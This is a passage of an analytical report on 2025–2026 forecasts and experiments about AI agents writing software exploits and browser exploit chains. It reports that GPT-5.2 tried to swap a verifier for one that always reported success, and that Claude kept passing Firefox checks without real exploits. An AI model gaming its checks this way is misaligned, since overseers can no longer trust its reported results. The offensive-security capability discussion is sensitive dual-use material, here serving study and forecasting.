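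Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved the harder exploit in 2025 with a researcher's guidance, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed on its own. Forescout saw the newer model get sidetracked by small command errors and abandon its original plan, and suspected that a person would have corrected it in time.

Forescout also tried the models on OpenNDS, real software that runs login pages for Wi-Fi networks. Three of the eight models found a serious exploitable flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 found one that Forescout's own analysts had missed. In another test, a system of agents produced 72 alerts about the newest version of OpenNDS and dismissed 66 as false. Another agent tested the remaining six on a running copy and rejected four, leaving two real bugs. Heelan had no such filter in 2025 and had to sort through o3's reports himself.

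Forescout sells security products, so it benefits when customers fear AI attackers. Between the two studies, it released a suite of AI agents for security work, so it now also benefits when customers trust AI to defend them. The 2026 results, which Forescout called a wake-up call, therefore suit its business better than the poor results of 2025. Neither study involved a browser, a kernel or an exploit chain.

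### Specialists who kept exploitation for people

In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Dave Aitel and Dan Geer (2025) thought models could excel at quickly finding vulnerabilities in open-source libraries. But they wrote that deciding whether an attacker could really exploit one "requires distinctly human expertise", because it depends on whether hostile data can reach the faulty code, how the software is configured, and which protections are in the way. They considered this analysis firmly beyond the AI of June 2025. Aitel had joined OpenAI in 2024, so he had no obvious commercial reason to play down what models could do. Geer is a veteran security researcher and a fellow at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

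Aitel and Geer also noted that bugs are plentiful but few people can turn one into a successful attack, "at least for now". They called language models a promising step towards judging which bugs are dangerous, since a model can simulate how people use a program and how an attacker might behave. So they expected this limit on exploitation to change, though they did not guess when.

Chris Rohlf, who had criticised the GPT-4 experiments of 2024, went into more detail in August 2025 in *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He argued that a model's exploits generally become less precise and reliable as the task gets more complex. To exploit memory corruption, for example, an attacker has to arrange the program's memory and get past mitigations that don't appear in the vulnerable code. A model can't learn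 about those mitigations from that code alone, so it may have to study how developers build the program, then run it and watch what happens.

Rohlf therefore wrote that current models could not produce such exploits "in a zero-shot manner", meaning without examples or trial and error. This is much narrower than saying that they couldn't produce them at all, because an agent with a debugger can run the program and try again. Google had already given models a debugger in Project Naptime. For the time being, Rohlf expected models to prepare parts that people could reuse in several exploits, for instance against the same browser. That would speed up work on chains but leave the design to a person.

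Phil Venables of Google Cloud raised a more general doubt when he spoke to the newsletter tl;dr sec at the 2025 RSA Conference, a large security industry event. The newsletter's summary lists advanced use of AI by attackers as overhyped, because attackers were mostly using AI for phishing emails and deepfakes, not to find new vulnerabilities or attack chains. Venables was talking about what attackers did, which can lag well behind what models can do.

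### The UK's forecast to 2027

Unlike these specialists, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber threats, gave a date. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on May 7, 2025, it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would still need to be involved. British government analysts use a fixed scale of probability terms, on which "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent.

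This is a better forecast than "soon", but it would still be hard to tell whether it came true, because the NCSC did not define an advanced attack or say whether "to 2027" included that year. The forecast was also about end-to-end attacks rather than exploit chains. An end-to-end attack includes choosing a way in, avoiding detection and stealing data, so an agent could build a full browser chain unaided and still not have carried one out. An agent could also attack a poorly defended company from start to finish without any exploit chain.

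The NCSC was less cautious in its forecasts about exploits. It thought AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development would "highly likely" be the most significant development. It was almost certain that AI would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, and thought it highly likely that skilled groups able to adapt or build their own models would get better at finding and exploiting zero-days. These forecasts all concerned people working with AI, as Heelan's did.

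### The October essay

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published in the trade magazine CSO on October 8, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote that AI agents were already hacking computers and improving faster than most people had expected. Heather Adkins leads Google's Office of Cybersecurity Resilience, Gadi Evron is a security entrepreneur, and Bruce Schneier is a technologist who later called the Mythos announcement a PR play.

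Much of the evidence Adkins and colleagues cited was about finding bugs. In June, XBOW's AI reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive bug reports, after submitting over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. In August, the seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. Adkins and colleagues called these vulnerabilities new, but the organisers had planted them for the contest. Google had also announced that Big Sleep had found dozens of flaws in open-source software.

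The rest concerned crime and hacking tools. Ukraine's cyber response team had found Russian malware that used a language model to write its commands during an attack. Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand. The essay also mentioned HexStrike-AI and Villager, tools that automate many steps of an attack, and a research team that had reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. The team's work was the closest of these to exploit development, but it again involved known flaws.

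Adkins and two colleagues concluded from this that a tipping point was on the horizon. Attackers had long had the advantage over defenders, they wrote, and AI could "tip the scales completely". Agents might look for new vulnerabilities during an attack, which had previously taken people months of preparation. Rare expertise would become widely available, and average criminals would benefit most. They also wrote of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers", but did not say when any of this would happen.

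Adkins and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that AI was making attacks faster and cheaper, but not their statement that agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers" in sophistication. A top place on a leaderboard can reflect many modest bugs, and the criminal cases involved ordinary companies, not hardened browsers or phones. None of the examples was an exploit for a current browser or kernel. A few paragraphs later, they wrote that the most skilled hackers would "likely retain an edge for now", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement.

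The word "chain" adds to the confusion. When the three say that agents can chain together parts of an operation, they mean stages such as scouting a network, breaking in and stealing data. An agent can do all of these with a stolen password. This is dangerous, possibly more so for most companies than a browser exploit, but it is little evidence of whether an agent can escape a sandbox.

They admitted to speculating only at the end, after describing how defenders might use AI to find and repair bugs until networks could heal themselves. Adkins was more careful in *The One With Heather Adkins*, a Google podcast recorded on November 11. She said that attackers mostly used language models to be more productive, as businesses did, and had begun to hand them whole tasks, such as rewriting malware to avoid detection. People "might" begin to see an AI that could hack a named company from start to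 finish, she said. She described the situation as a "glide path" and said that AI hackers would waste much of their time on things that didn't work.

Shortly afterwards, a real campaign tested the essay and the NCSC's forecast. According to Quartz, Anthropic found that attackers had used AI to automate 80 to 90 percent of their work, including finding vulnerabilities and writing custom exploit code. People stepped in only at a handful of critical decision points. The essay was right about the speed and breadth of automation, and the NCSC has so far been right that people would stay involved. Neither prediction depended on how difficult the exploits were.

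### Who changed their view

Schneier's view changed the most. In 2024 he wrote that AIs weren't yet very good at finding vulnerabilities, and within about a year he compared them to elite hackers. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he wrote that AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities had increased "dramatically over the past few months". AI may therefore have gained much of the ability that the October essay described after the essay was published.

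By August 2025, Rohlf had changed his mind about simple web flaws. In 2024 he had dismissed GPT-4's successes because the agent could copy public exploits. He now accepted that models could write exploits for these flaws, with minor corrections by a person, because their training data contained so many examples. Most new vulnerabilities are variants of old ones, so he now saw models' repetition of familiar patterns as a strength. He remained doubtful about memory corruption, which matters more for browser chains.

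In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI over the next two years, but warned that one could affect zero-day exploit development. In 2025 it replaced that assumption with a warning that technical surprise was likely. Forescout reported that experienced criminals, who had been sceptical about using AI to find and exploit bugs, were starting to see its potential.

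Heelan changed his mind about how useful models were for finding bugs, but in May 2025 he still did not expect them to replace expert exploit developers. He revised that view only after an experiment with the QuickJS JavaScript engine, which he described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026).

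## January 2026: Sean Heelan's experiment and forecast

On January 18, 2026, Heelan reported that AI agents had written more than 40 working exploits for a previously unknown vulnerability. He concluded that exploit development would soon depend on how much computing power a group could buy rather than how many hackers it employed. Eight months earlier, he had told exploit developers that machines weren't about to replace them. The new results changed his expectations of what AI would automate and when.

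### Forty exploits for one bug

The target was QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine that developers can embed in other programs. An agent Heelan had built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a memory flaw in it. He then asked two groups of agents to exploit the flaw, one running on Opus 4.5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

According to Heelan's technical write-up, *Anamnesis*, each agent received a report on the bug, an input that triggered it and ordinary debugging tools. The instructions covered the goal and the tools, but not the inner workings of QuickJS or ways past any defence. The bug was a zero-day, so the agents had no public exploit to copy. Rohlf's main objection to the 2024 GPT-4 experiment therefore did not apply.

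Both models turned the bug into a primitive that let them read and change the program's memory at will. Their next steps depended on the scenario, because Heelan varied the defences and sometimes the goal, for example from opening a command line to contacting an attacker's server. In one scenario, the exploit had to find every memory location itself, so that it would also work on other versions of the software.

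GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. (Heelan's post counts six scenarios, but the write-up lists seven set-ups.) Opus 4.5 failed one of these in all ten runs. Heelan didn't test it on the other, the hardest scenario, because he had seen it struggle with similar tasks and wanted to concentrate his resources on GPT-5.2. He thought GPT-5.2 had an edge, but warned in *Anamnesis* that ten runs per scenario were too few to rank the models.

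Each run could normally use up to 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. With Opus 4.5, 30 million tokens cost about $30. The agents solved most scenarios in less than an hour, and the fastest exploit took about 30 minutes and 6 million tokens.

For the hardest scenario, Heelan doubled the token limit to 60 million. The agent had to write a specified string to a file. The defences randomised the layout of memory, stopped data from running as code and restricted how an attacker could redirect the program, partly through processor features. A sandbox kept the program from starting other programs, and Heelan had removed QuickJS's built-in file functions. GPT-5.2 succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents at once and put the true cost closer to $150. He stopped the experiment at the first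 success, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 would solve the task.

The agents wrote these exploits unaided, but Heelan built the environment and the verifiers, and he passed the bug from the agent that found it to the agents that exploited it. The verifiers needed particular care. In the scenario that banned fixed memory locations, the verifier used Opus 4.5 to check whether the exploit contained any. GPT-5.2 once tried to replace the software behind this check with a version that always reported success.

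### Tokens instead of hackers

Heelan wrote that people should start assuming that "in the near future" a state's or group's ability to develop exploits, break into networks, gain more control of them and stay inside would be limited by "their token throughput over time, and not the number of hackers they employ". He called this change industrialisation.

Heelan's forecast is partly advice about what to prepare for. He said that nothing was certain, and that it would be better to prepare for something that never happened than to be caught unprepared. He was more confident about finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and said he would be more surprised if language models did not industrialise this work than if they did. OpenAI had reported that Aardvark, its project for finding bugs with AI, found more and better bugs as it used more tokens. Heelan's own experiments were limited by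 his budget rather than by the models' ability.

The forecast has no specific target and no deadline beyond "near future". It could also come true without any agent building a browser chain, if tokens became the main limit on attacks against easier software. Heelan was more specific about internet-connected devices such as routers and cameras. He was almost certain that someone could give an agent the built-in software of a huge number of these devices and get working exploits in less than a week of work.

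According to Heelan, an organisation can industrialise a task only if it meets two conditions. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which requires a suitable environment, suitable tools and a model that can learn from each result and choose a sensible next step. Second, the agent must have an accurate, fast and automatic verifier.

Exploit development meets both conditions well, because the verifier only has to check whether the software did something it shouldn't be able to do. QuickJS can't normally open a network connection, so if it opens one, the exploit has worked. Other security work is harder to check. In a Hacker News discussion of the post, reproduced on the site frontpage, the user moyix doubted that anyone could write a simple script to recognise a logic error in an arbitrary application.

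Heelan added that industrialisation is easier if the agent can search for a solution offline and use it later. An attacker can install a browser on a private computer and crash it thousands of times without anyone noticing, but cannot practise this way inside a company's live network. Heelan listed several parts of an intrusion that require some searching in the real environment, including getting in, moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data. One wrong action there can lead defenders to detect and remove the agent and may expose the whole operation, and using more tokens would not undo that.

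Heelan therefore thought his experiments provided less evidence about live intrusions. He suggested watching whether AI could automate a similar job, keeping companies' online services running. An agent doing that work can't experiment freely either, because if it deletes the live database, it has failed for good. Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job. If companies began to sell agents that could do it, he would think it more likely that the same models could operate inside a victim's network.

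Building a browser chain is mostly offline work, unlike using one against a particular person. The experiment therefore supports the part of Heelan's forecast about developing exploits better than the part about breaking into networks and staying there.

### The distance from QuickJS to Chrome

Heelan cautioned that QuickJS has about 74,000 lines of code, roughly a tenth as many as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. He thought models could probably exploit those engines too, either then or in the near future, but said nobody could be sure without spending the tokens to find out.

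Heelan also cautioned that the agents had not found new, general ways to break any defence. They used known gaps, as human exploit developers usually do. He had never seen GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario and could not find it online, though he suspected that professionals knew it. In the frontpage copy of the discussion, one user linked to notes from 2017 on what appears to be the same mechanism, so the model may have adapted a published method.

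No agent escaped a sandbox, which is a more serious limitation for forecasts about chains. The user viraptor pointed this out about the hardest scenario, where the sandbox stopped the program from starting other programs but let it write a file, which was all the task required. Heelan called the results "exploit chains", but each used a single vulnerability in one program. The closest equivalent in Chrome would be an attack on V8, after which the attacker would still have to get past V8's own sandbox, the process sandbox and perhaps the kernel.

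Another user, jdefr89, who works in vulnerability research, compared the target to exercises from hacking competitions. jdefr89 argued that models had seen so many of these exercises that they could repeat large parts of an exploit from memory. Thomas Ptacek, writing as tptacek, replied to a different critic that most cutting-edge exploit development targets programs written in C, which made QuickJS a "meaningful model problem". That is a good defence of the experiment as a test of exploiting an engine, but the experiment barely tested the sandbox.

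Commenters also disagreed about how much mitigations matter. The user ahartmetz thought that finding a vulnerability was the hard part, and that getting past mitigations was tedious but nearly always possible. Another user, staticassertion, replied that this bug was of the most powerful kind because it let the attacker read and write memory freely, and most mitigations aren't designed to stop an attacker who can do that. staticassertion added that mitigations completely stop many weaker bugs, so an attacker almost always needs several bugs that work together. Tokens can replace most of the remaining human work if ahartmetz is right, but staticassertion's view implies that an agent also needs a supply of suitable bugs.

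Heelan wanted AI companies and government AI security institutes to test models on zero-days in real, well-defended software. Most evaluations used competition exercises, artificial programs or old vulnerabilities, which he thought revealed little about how models would do against such targets. He asked companies to report how many billions of tokens they had used attacking the Linux kernel and Firefox, and how many exploits this had produced, even if there were none. ExploitBench later met part of this request by testing models on 41 bugs in V8. According to Epoch AI, it keeps the usual defences on, but all of the bugs already had fixes.

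### What repeated attempts can buy

Heelan's argument depends on agents losing little when they fail and being able to try again. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. A chain has four stages, and an agent has a 10 percent chance of completing any stage in one attempt. The agent can use a verifier to check whether it has completed a stage, so it can keep that result and move on.

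If the agent tries each stage only once, its chance of building the chain is 0.1 multiplied by itself four times, or 0.01 percent. With 30 independent attempts at a stage, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent. The agent therefore completes each stage about 96 percent of the time, and all four about 84 percent of the time. For n stages, a success chance of p per attempt and k attempts per stage, the formula is:

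> Chance of a chain = [1 − (1 − p)^k]^n

At Heelan's usual limit of about $30 per run, all 120 attempts would cost at most $3,600, though attempts against Chrome would probably need far more tokens. Most of the benefit depends on having a verifier for each stage. An agent that could test only the finished chain might use the same 120 attempts for 30 complete passes, and would succeed about 0.3 percent of the time.

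The formula also assumes that the model can eventually complete every stage. If each stage instead has a 20 percent chance of being impossible for the model, the chance of completing a chain falls to about 34 percent. Unlimited attempts would raise it to only 41 percent, the chance that all four stages are possible.

| Assumption | Chance of a four-stage chain |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each stage | 0.01% |
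| 30 independent attempts at each stage | 84% |
| 30 similar attempts, worth only 5 independent ones | 3% |
| 30 independent attempts, but each stage has a 20% chance of being impossible | 34% |
| The same, with a second bug to try at every stage | 80% |

Heelan's forecast depends on the model having a reasonable chance of success at every stage, so that spending more on repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. Sceptics assume that some stages are impossible for the model, in which case spending more would not help. The experiment can't show which assumption is right. Opus 4.5 failed one scenario in all ten runs, but an agent with a 10 percent chance of success per run would fail all ten about 35 percent of the time.

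Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, from later in 2026, contains evidence for both sides. Claude found an approach that worked after 27 had failed, but it never figured out how to exploit another Chrome bug that the person guiding it knew how to exploit.

Heelan's argument also depends on the attempts differing from one another. In the discussion that frontpage copied, the user Vetch argued that attackers and defenders who use the same models will probably find overlapping solutions. Repeated attempts by one model could overlap for the same reason. If the model makes the same mistake every time, 30 attempts might be equivalent to only five independent ones, which would reduce the 84 percent to about 3 percent. Heelan's agents did vary somewhat, finding several different ways through the same defences.

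The simple formula leaves out an attacker's option to give up on a bug and try a different one. If every stage had a second bug, and the model made 30 attempts at that one too, the chance in the last example would rise from 34 percent to about 80 percent. This assumes that the second bug is no harder than the first and that the model doesn't fail on both for the same reason. Bugs that lead out of Chrome's sandbox may also be too scarce for an attacker to have spares. An agent's ability to find bugs could therefore still matter to a chain after it had a bug for every stage.

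### Other forecasts from the same month

Several other forecasts from around January 2026 were more dramatic than Heelan's. *AI and Security*, from the German technology outlet heise online, treated industrialisation as having already happened. It said attackers could now afford a stock of zero-day exploits for almost every internet-connected device. Heelan had predicted something similar for routers and cameras but had not tested it, and his experiment covered one bug in one small engine.

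In Will Knight's Wired article *AI's Hacking Skills Are Approaching an 'Inflection Point'*, the computer scientist Dawn Song said that the security skills of leading models had "increased drastically in the last few months". Song helped create CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. Claude Sonnet 4 found about 20 percent of them in July 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 30 percent that October. This was quick progress at finding bugs, not at building exploit chains. The founders of RunSybil, a start-up that sells an AI tool for finding security weaknesses, told Knight that attackers might gain an advantage in the near term. Song expected AI that writes safer code to help defenders in the long run.

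Schneier (2026) predicted in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* that automatic exploitation would be "a major change in cybersecurity" and said that things were happening fast. His post quoted a report that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a publicly known flaw and immediately written code to exploit it. Exploiting known flaws this way endangers companies that are slow to install updates, but it is much easier than exploiting a new bug in a browser.

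In the message *feeling the air*, Aitel (2026) compared hackers testing language models to vultures circling over Miami Beach to find rising air. Aitel wrote that "Something has shifted", but included nothing specific enough to check. The message was also a job advertisement for OpenAI's Aardvark team.

Security vendors were divided. Eric Doerr (2026), chief product officer at Tenable, said AI might find "a new zero day or two" but was not finding novel attack techniques. His estimate of zero days already looked too low, because AI agents and models had by then found unknown flaws in SQLite, the Linux kernel and QuickJS. Heelan's results are consistent with Doerr's point about techniques but make it less reassuring, because the agents succeeded without inventing any new way to break a defence.

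runZero (2026), a company that helps customers find exposed devices on their networks, predicted that attackers would not suddenly become more capable in 2026, only much louder. It expected AI to give them "scale, not precision". People were already publishing AI-written exploits for every major vulnerability, and most of these did not work. Heelan's use of verifiers explains how this could be true while his agents produced exploits that did work. An attacker who tests every exploit can throw away the failures, while someone who publishes untested code leaves defenders to sort through it. runZero's forecast was reasonable for careless attackers but gave little reason to expect the same from skilled ones.

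In CRN's *Top 6 Cybersecurity And AI Predictions For 2026* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike predicted that AI vulnerability research would become "more practical" that year and put more vulnerabilities on the market. Oliver Tavakoli, chief technology officer of the security company Vectra AI, found it believable that things would get ten times worse for defenders within 18 months to two years, though the researchers he had asked expected about five times worse on average. He admitted that this was partly intuition and did not say how to measure it.

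Two commenters on Heelan's post made predictions more directly about exploit development. In the frontpage copy, saagarjha expected models to defeat many incomplete mitigations soon, which would force people to fix them and make software more secure, at least briefly. simonw expected any organisation running a swarm of exploit-writing agents to need experts to set it up and operate it. If so, the number of skilled people would still matter, though each could direct far more work than before.

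## February to early April 2026: the forecast that full chains would come soon

In January 2026, Heelan's agents exploited a bug in a small JavaScript engine. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic published the results of a similar test on Firefox's much larger engine, in which Claude succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Yet before the end of March, Thomas Ptacek predicted that agents would soon build full chains, and none of the veteran researchers he consulted disputed that agents were heading that way.

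### Five hundred bugs, two exploits

On February 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that they had used it to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them decades old. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model needed little or no prompting. The researchers gave it debugging and fuzzing tools without telling it how to use them. They focused on memory corruption bugs because crashes make them easy to confirm. People checked the bugs before Anthropic reported them.

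The announcement described three bugs. After fuzzing and reading the code had failed, Claude found one by studying an earlier security fix and another by searching for functions that programmers often misuse. To find the third, in a library for GIF images, it had to work out how a compression method could make data longer. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, passed on the news, and a reader called Max replied that three examples were too few for hundreds of bugs. Max also doubted that one of the three was exploitable. The announcement didn't show whether it was, because it described ways to trigger bugs rather than working exploits.

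On March 6, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in 2025. In a separate test, the researchers gave Claude the bugs they had reported to Mozilla and asked it to write exploits that would read and write files on the target machine. They ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and Claude succeeded in two cases.

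Both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections, including the process sandbox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that the target was a stripped-down program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. They gave Claude about 350 attempts, with varying hints about which code to look at. A verifier checked the results, and the researchers had to strengthen it several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit.

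Five other Claude models failed completely, including Opus 4.5, which had exploited QuickJS in most of Heelan's scenarios. Success against a small engine therefore did not reliably predict success against a large one. Ben Asher and colleagues also suspected that the bug in their case study was unusually easy to exploit, because Claude did not need to arrange the program's memory elaborately or use another exploit to get past a mitigation.

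Chains could be affordable even at this success rate. If there were 350 attempts, each cost about $11 and succeeded about 0.6 percent of the time. By the formula for repeated attempts, an agent would need about 550 attempts, costing $6,300, for a 96 percent chance of completing one stage. Four such stages would cost about $25,000, far less than the cost of the years of expert work that XBOW estimated for a Chrome chain. But this calculation applies the average success rate on Firefox to every stage. Claude tried dozens of bugs, and some may have been impossible for it regardless of the number of attempts. The test also left out the sandbox, which might have been harder than everything else.

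### What Anthropic expected next

Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage. They thought the gap was unlikely to last "very long", judging by the rate of progress. They said Claude wasn't yet writing full chains but was getting "much closer".

Ben Asher and colleagues gave no date and did not say how small the gap would have to become. Still, their forecast was easier to check than most, because they could repeat their test on the next model. If a later Claude exploited many of the same Firefox bugs, the gap would have narrowed. That result would not show that the model could build a full chain, since the test had no sandbox.

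They may also have had information that the public lacked. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* includes a timeline, citing Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Mythos Preview became available inside the company on February 24. That was ten days before the Firefox posts and six weeks before the public announcement. If they had already watched the model write exploits, their forecast was partly a report of what they had seen. The timeline doesn't show whether Ben Asher and colleagues had watched it do this by March 6.

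Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both projects, discussed Opus 4.6 in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), an interview recorded on March 19 with Ptacek as one of the interviewers. He said Opus 4.6 was the first model to show "any sign of life" at exploitation, but that a person could write the Firefox exploit much better and faster. He expected models to keep improving for at least the next 6 to 12 months and said they could find bugs and "potentially soon exploit them".

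### A FreeBSD exploit in a day

Opus 4.6 did better with a person guiding it. On March 26, the developers of FreeBSD, an operating system used mostly on servers, published a warning about a flaw in its kernel and credited Carlini and Claude with finding it. Three days later, a researcher at the security company Calif asked Claude for an exploit at 9:45 in the morning. By 5 in the afternoon, Claude had a working exploit that took full control of a FreeBSD machine over the network, according to Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026). Claude worked for about four of those hours, and the researcher was away for much of the time.

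Calif believed this was the first remote kernel exploit for which AI had both found the bug and written the attack. According to flyingpenguin, however, Carlini found the bug with one model, Mythos Preview, and Calif wrote the attack with another, Opus 4.6, which started from a public description of the bug after FreeBSD had fixed it.

Claude had the researcher's help with the exploit. Calif published the researcher's 44 messages to Claude, many of which concern the test machine or the write-up. In others, the researcher pointed out that a mitigation was missing, told Claude to study an earlier exploit for one step, and rejected ideas that would not have worked from outside the machine. Calif's account includes wrong memory positions and repeated crashes, so its statement that the exploit worked on the first try can only be true of the finished version.

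FreeBSD was also a fairly easy target. Its kernel did not randomize its memory layout, and a standard check for this type of overflow did not cover the affected memory. Calif acknowledged that a modern Linux kernel would have been harder to exploit. One commenter compared the work to exploit development in the 1990s. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* uses the bug to argue for stronger memory protection. The alliance was unsure whether AI had radically changed bug discovery or was another technique, like fuzzing, that finds bugs in places earlier techniques missed.

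The exploit was not a chain, because it crossed only one boundary, from the network into the kernel. But Calif drew a conclusion about exploit development in general, which people had long considered something "only humans" could do. "That line just moved", Calif wrote. In the comments on its blog, Calif told the person who had mentioned the 1990s that a lack of evidence so far did not show that AI couldn't write complex exploits, and suggested checking back as more results came out. The commenter, who already used AI for several parts of exploit development, agreed to check back. But the commenter said the claim that AI was on the way to consistently producing full iOS and Chrome chains without a human researcher felt "more like snake oil".

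Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three*, published later in 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 confirmed 39 more flaws in FreeBSD in March and that three of them led to working remote exploits, again with a person giving instructions. These results show that the first exploit was not a fluke, but they involved the same operating system, so they gave the commenter no evidence about Chrome or an iPhone.

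### Valid reports reach the kernel's maintainers

The people fixing bugs were seeing the change too. Willy Tarreau, a long-time Linux kernel maintainer, gave figures in a comment that Willison (2026) republished on April 3. About two years earlier, the kernel's security mailing list had received two or three reports a week. Over the past year this had risen to around ten a week, an increase Tarreau attributed entirely to "AI slop". Since the beginning of 2026 the list had received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, also said publicly in late March that the problem was real.

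In the Security Cryptography Whatever interview, a host who works on Chrome said that by March 19 its reward programme had received more than twice as many submissions as in all of February. That count includes submissions not confirmed as bugs. Carlini added that Mozilla's latest monthly total of real Firefox vulnerabilities was its highest in about two years, even excluding Anthropic's reports, but could not say whether AI was the cause.

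These figures are about finding bugs, not exploiting them. Finding more kernel bugs could still help someone who needs one for the last stage of a chain, as long as a sandboxed program can reach the bug. But Tarreau also reported that different people were finding the same bug, which had never happened before and now happened daily. An attacker who keeps such a bug secret may lose it as soon as someone else reports it. In May, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote that AI-detected bugs were "pretty much by definition not secret", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports*.

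In a longer version of the comment, *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, Tarreau also predicted a "huge mess" that might last a few years, followed by much better software. That software would be about as well tested as software was before 2000, when companies shipped it on disks and could not easily fix it later. Tarreau suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, in which case the reports would eventually clear the backlog of old bugs. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, replied that this would work only if developers applied the same scrutiny to new code before adding it.

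Another commenter in the *Significant raise of reports* discussion, hailfinger (2026), expected someone to use bugs from the backlog of syzbot, an automated kernel-testing system, in an exploit chain "pretty soon", if it wasn't happening already. hailfinger saw this as a way to force maintainers to pay attention to the backlog. The comment didn't specify whether a person or an AI would write the exploits.

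### Ptacek's argument

The discussion had begun with Ptacek's essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published on March 30 and partly inspired by the interview with Carlini. In it, Ptacek argues that AI agents will soon do most of the work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Ptacek first argues that even before anyone gives them a task, leading models encode how distant parts of large programs connect, every documented type of bug, and the known ways of turning a weak primitive into a strong one. The exploit developers Ptacek used to know had to learn such details one program at a time.

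Ptacek then describes vulnerability research as a search. A researcher recognises a familiar type of mistake, then works out whether hostile input can reach it and what an attacker could do with it. Ptacek thinks language models are especially good at such searches, and adds that an agent never gets bored. The main evidence is Carlini's method. Carlini ran the same short request once for each file in a project, so each attempt started in a different place, and then had Claude check each report. Ptacek gives the success rate as almost 100 percent. This must refer to the reports that survived checking, because Carlini agreed in the interview that most runs found nothing. The figure is also for finding bugs rather than writing exploits, and for the browser exploits Carlini recalled about two successes in 500 attempts.

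An exploit attempt is easy to test because it either works or fails. Search and automatic testing were also Heelan's two conditions in January.

Ptacek had expected AI vulnerability research to need a collection of specialised tools, and was a little disappointed that Carlini managed with scripts anyone could write in 15 minutes. Ptacek connects this to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that more data and computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Ptacek estimates that security researchers spend 20 percent of their time on computer science and 80 percent on enormous jigsaw puzzles, and says everyone now has "a universal jigsaw solver".

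If that is right, expert attention is no longer scarce, so attackers don't have to save it for the most valuable targets and can also aim at databases, routers and printers. In regional banks and hospitals, someone has to update many of these by hand. Ptacek worried more about them than about Chrome, iOS and Android, whose makers have money, expert staff and automatic updates. Even so, Ptacek told those makers to expect "an interesting 2026".

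Ptacek comes to chains late in the essay, when asking how long sandboxes and similar defences will hold. A system with four layers of sandboxes, kernels and other barriers is, to an agent, "an iterated version of the same problem". The forecast in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* follows directly:

> Agents will generate full-chain exploits, and they will do so soon.

The claim about layers is convincing as a description of the work. At every layer, an agent has to read code, look for a flaw it can reach from its current position, and test an exploit. It can also practise each layer separately, because a tester can start it inside a renderer that is treated as already compromised. An agent that gets better at this type of problem should therefore improve at several layers at once.

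But problems of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. Sandbox designers try to leave the confined program as little to attack as possible, so an agent may find plenty of bugs in the JavaScript engine and none that lead out of the process. Ptacek's own example of chaining didn't require escaping a sandbox. About a dozen years earlier, attackers had combined three details of Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, to run their own code, and all three were inside the framework.

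The strongest browser evidence at the time was the Firefox test, for which Anthropic had removed the sandbox. When Hacktron had Claude Opus attack an outdated version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the person guiding it chose a published bypass for V8's own sandbox and told Claude to combine it with the first bug. Claude could apparently combine the two, but this doesn't show that it could have chosen them itself.

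### What "soon" left open

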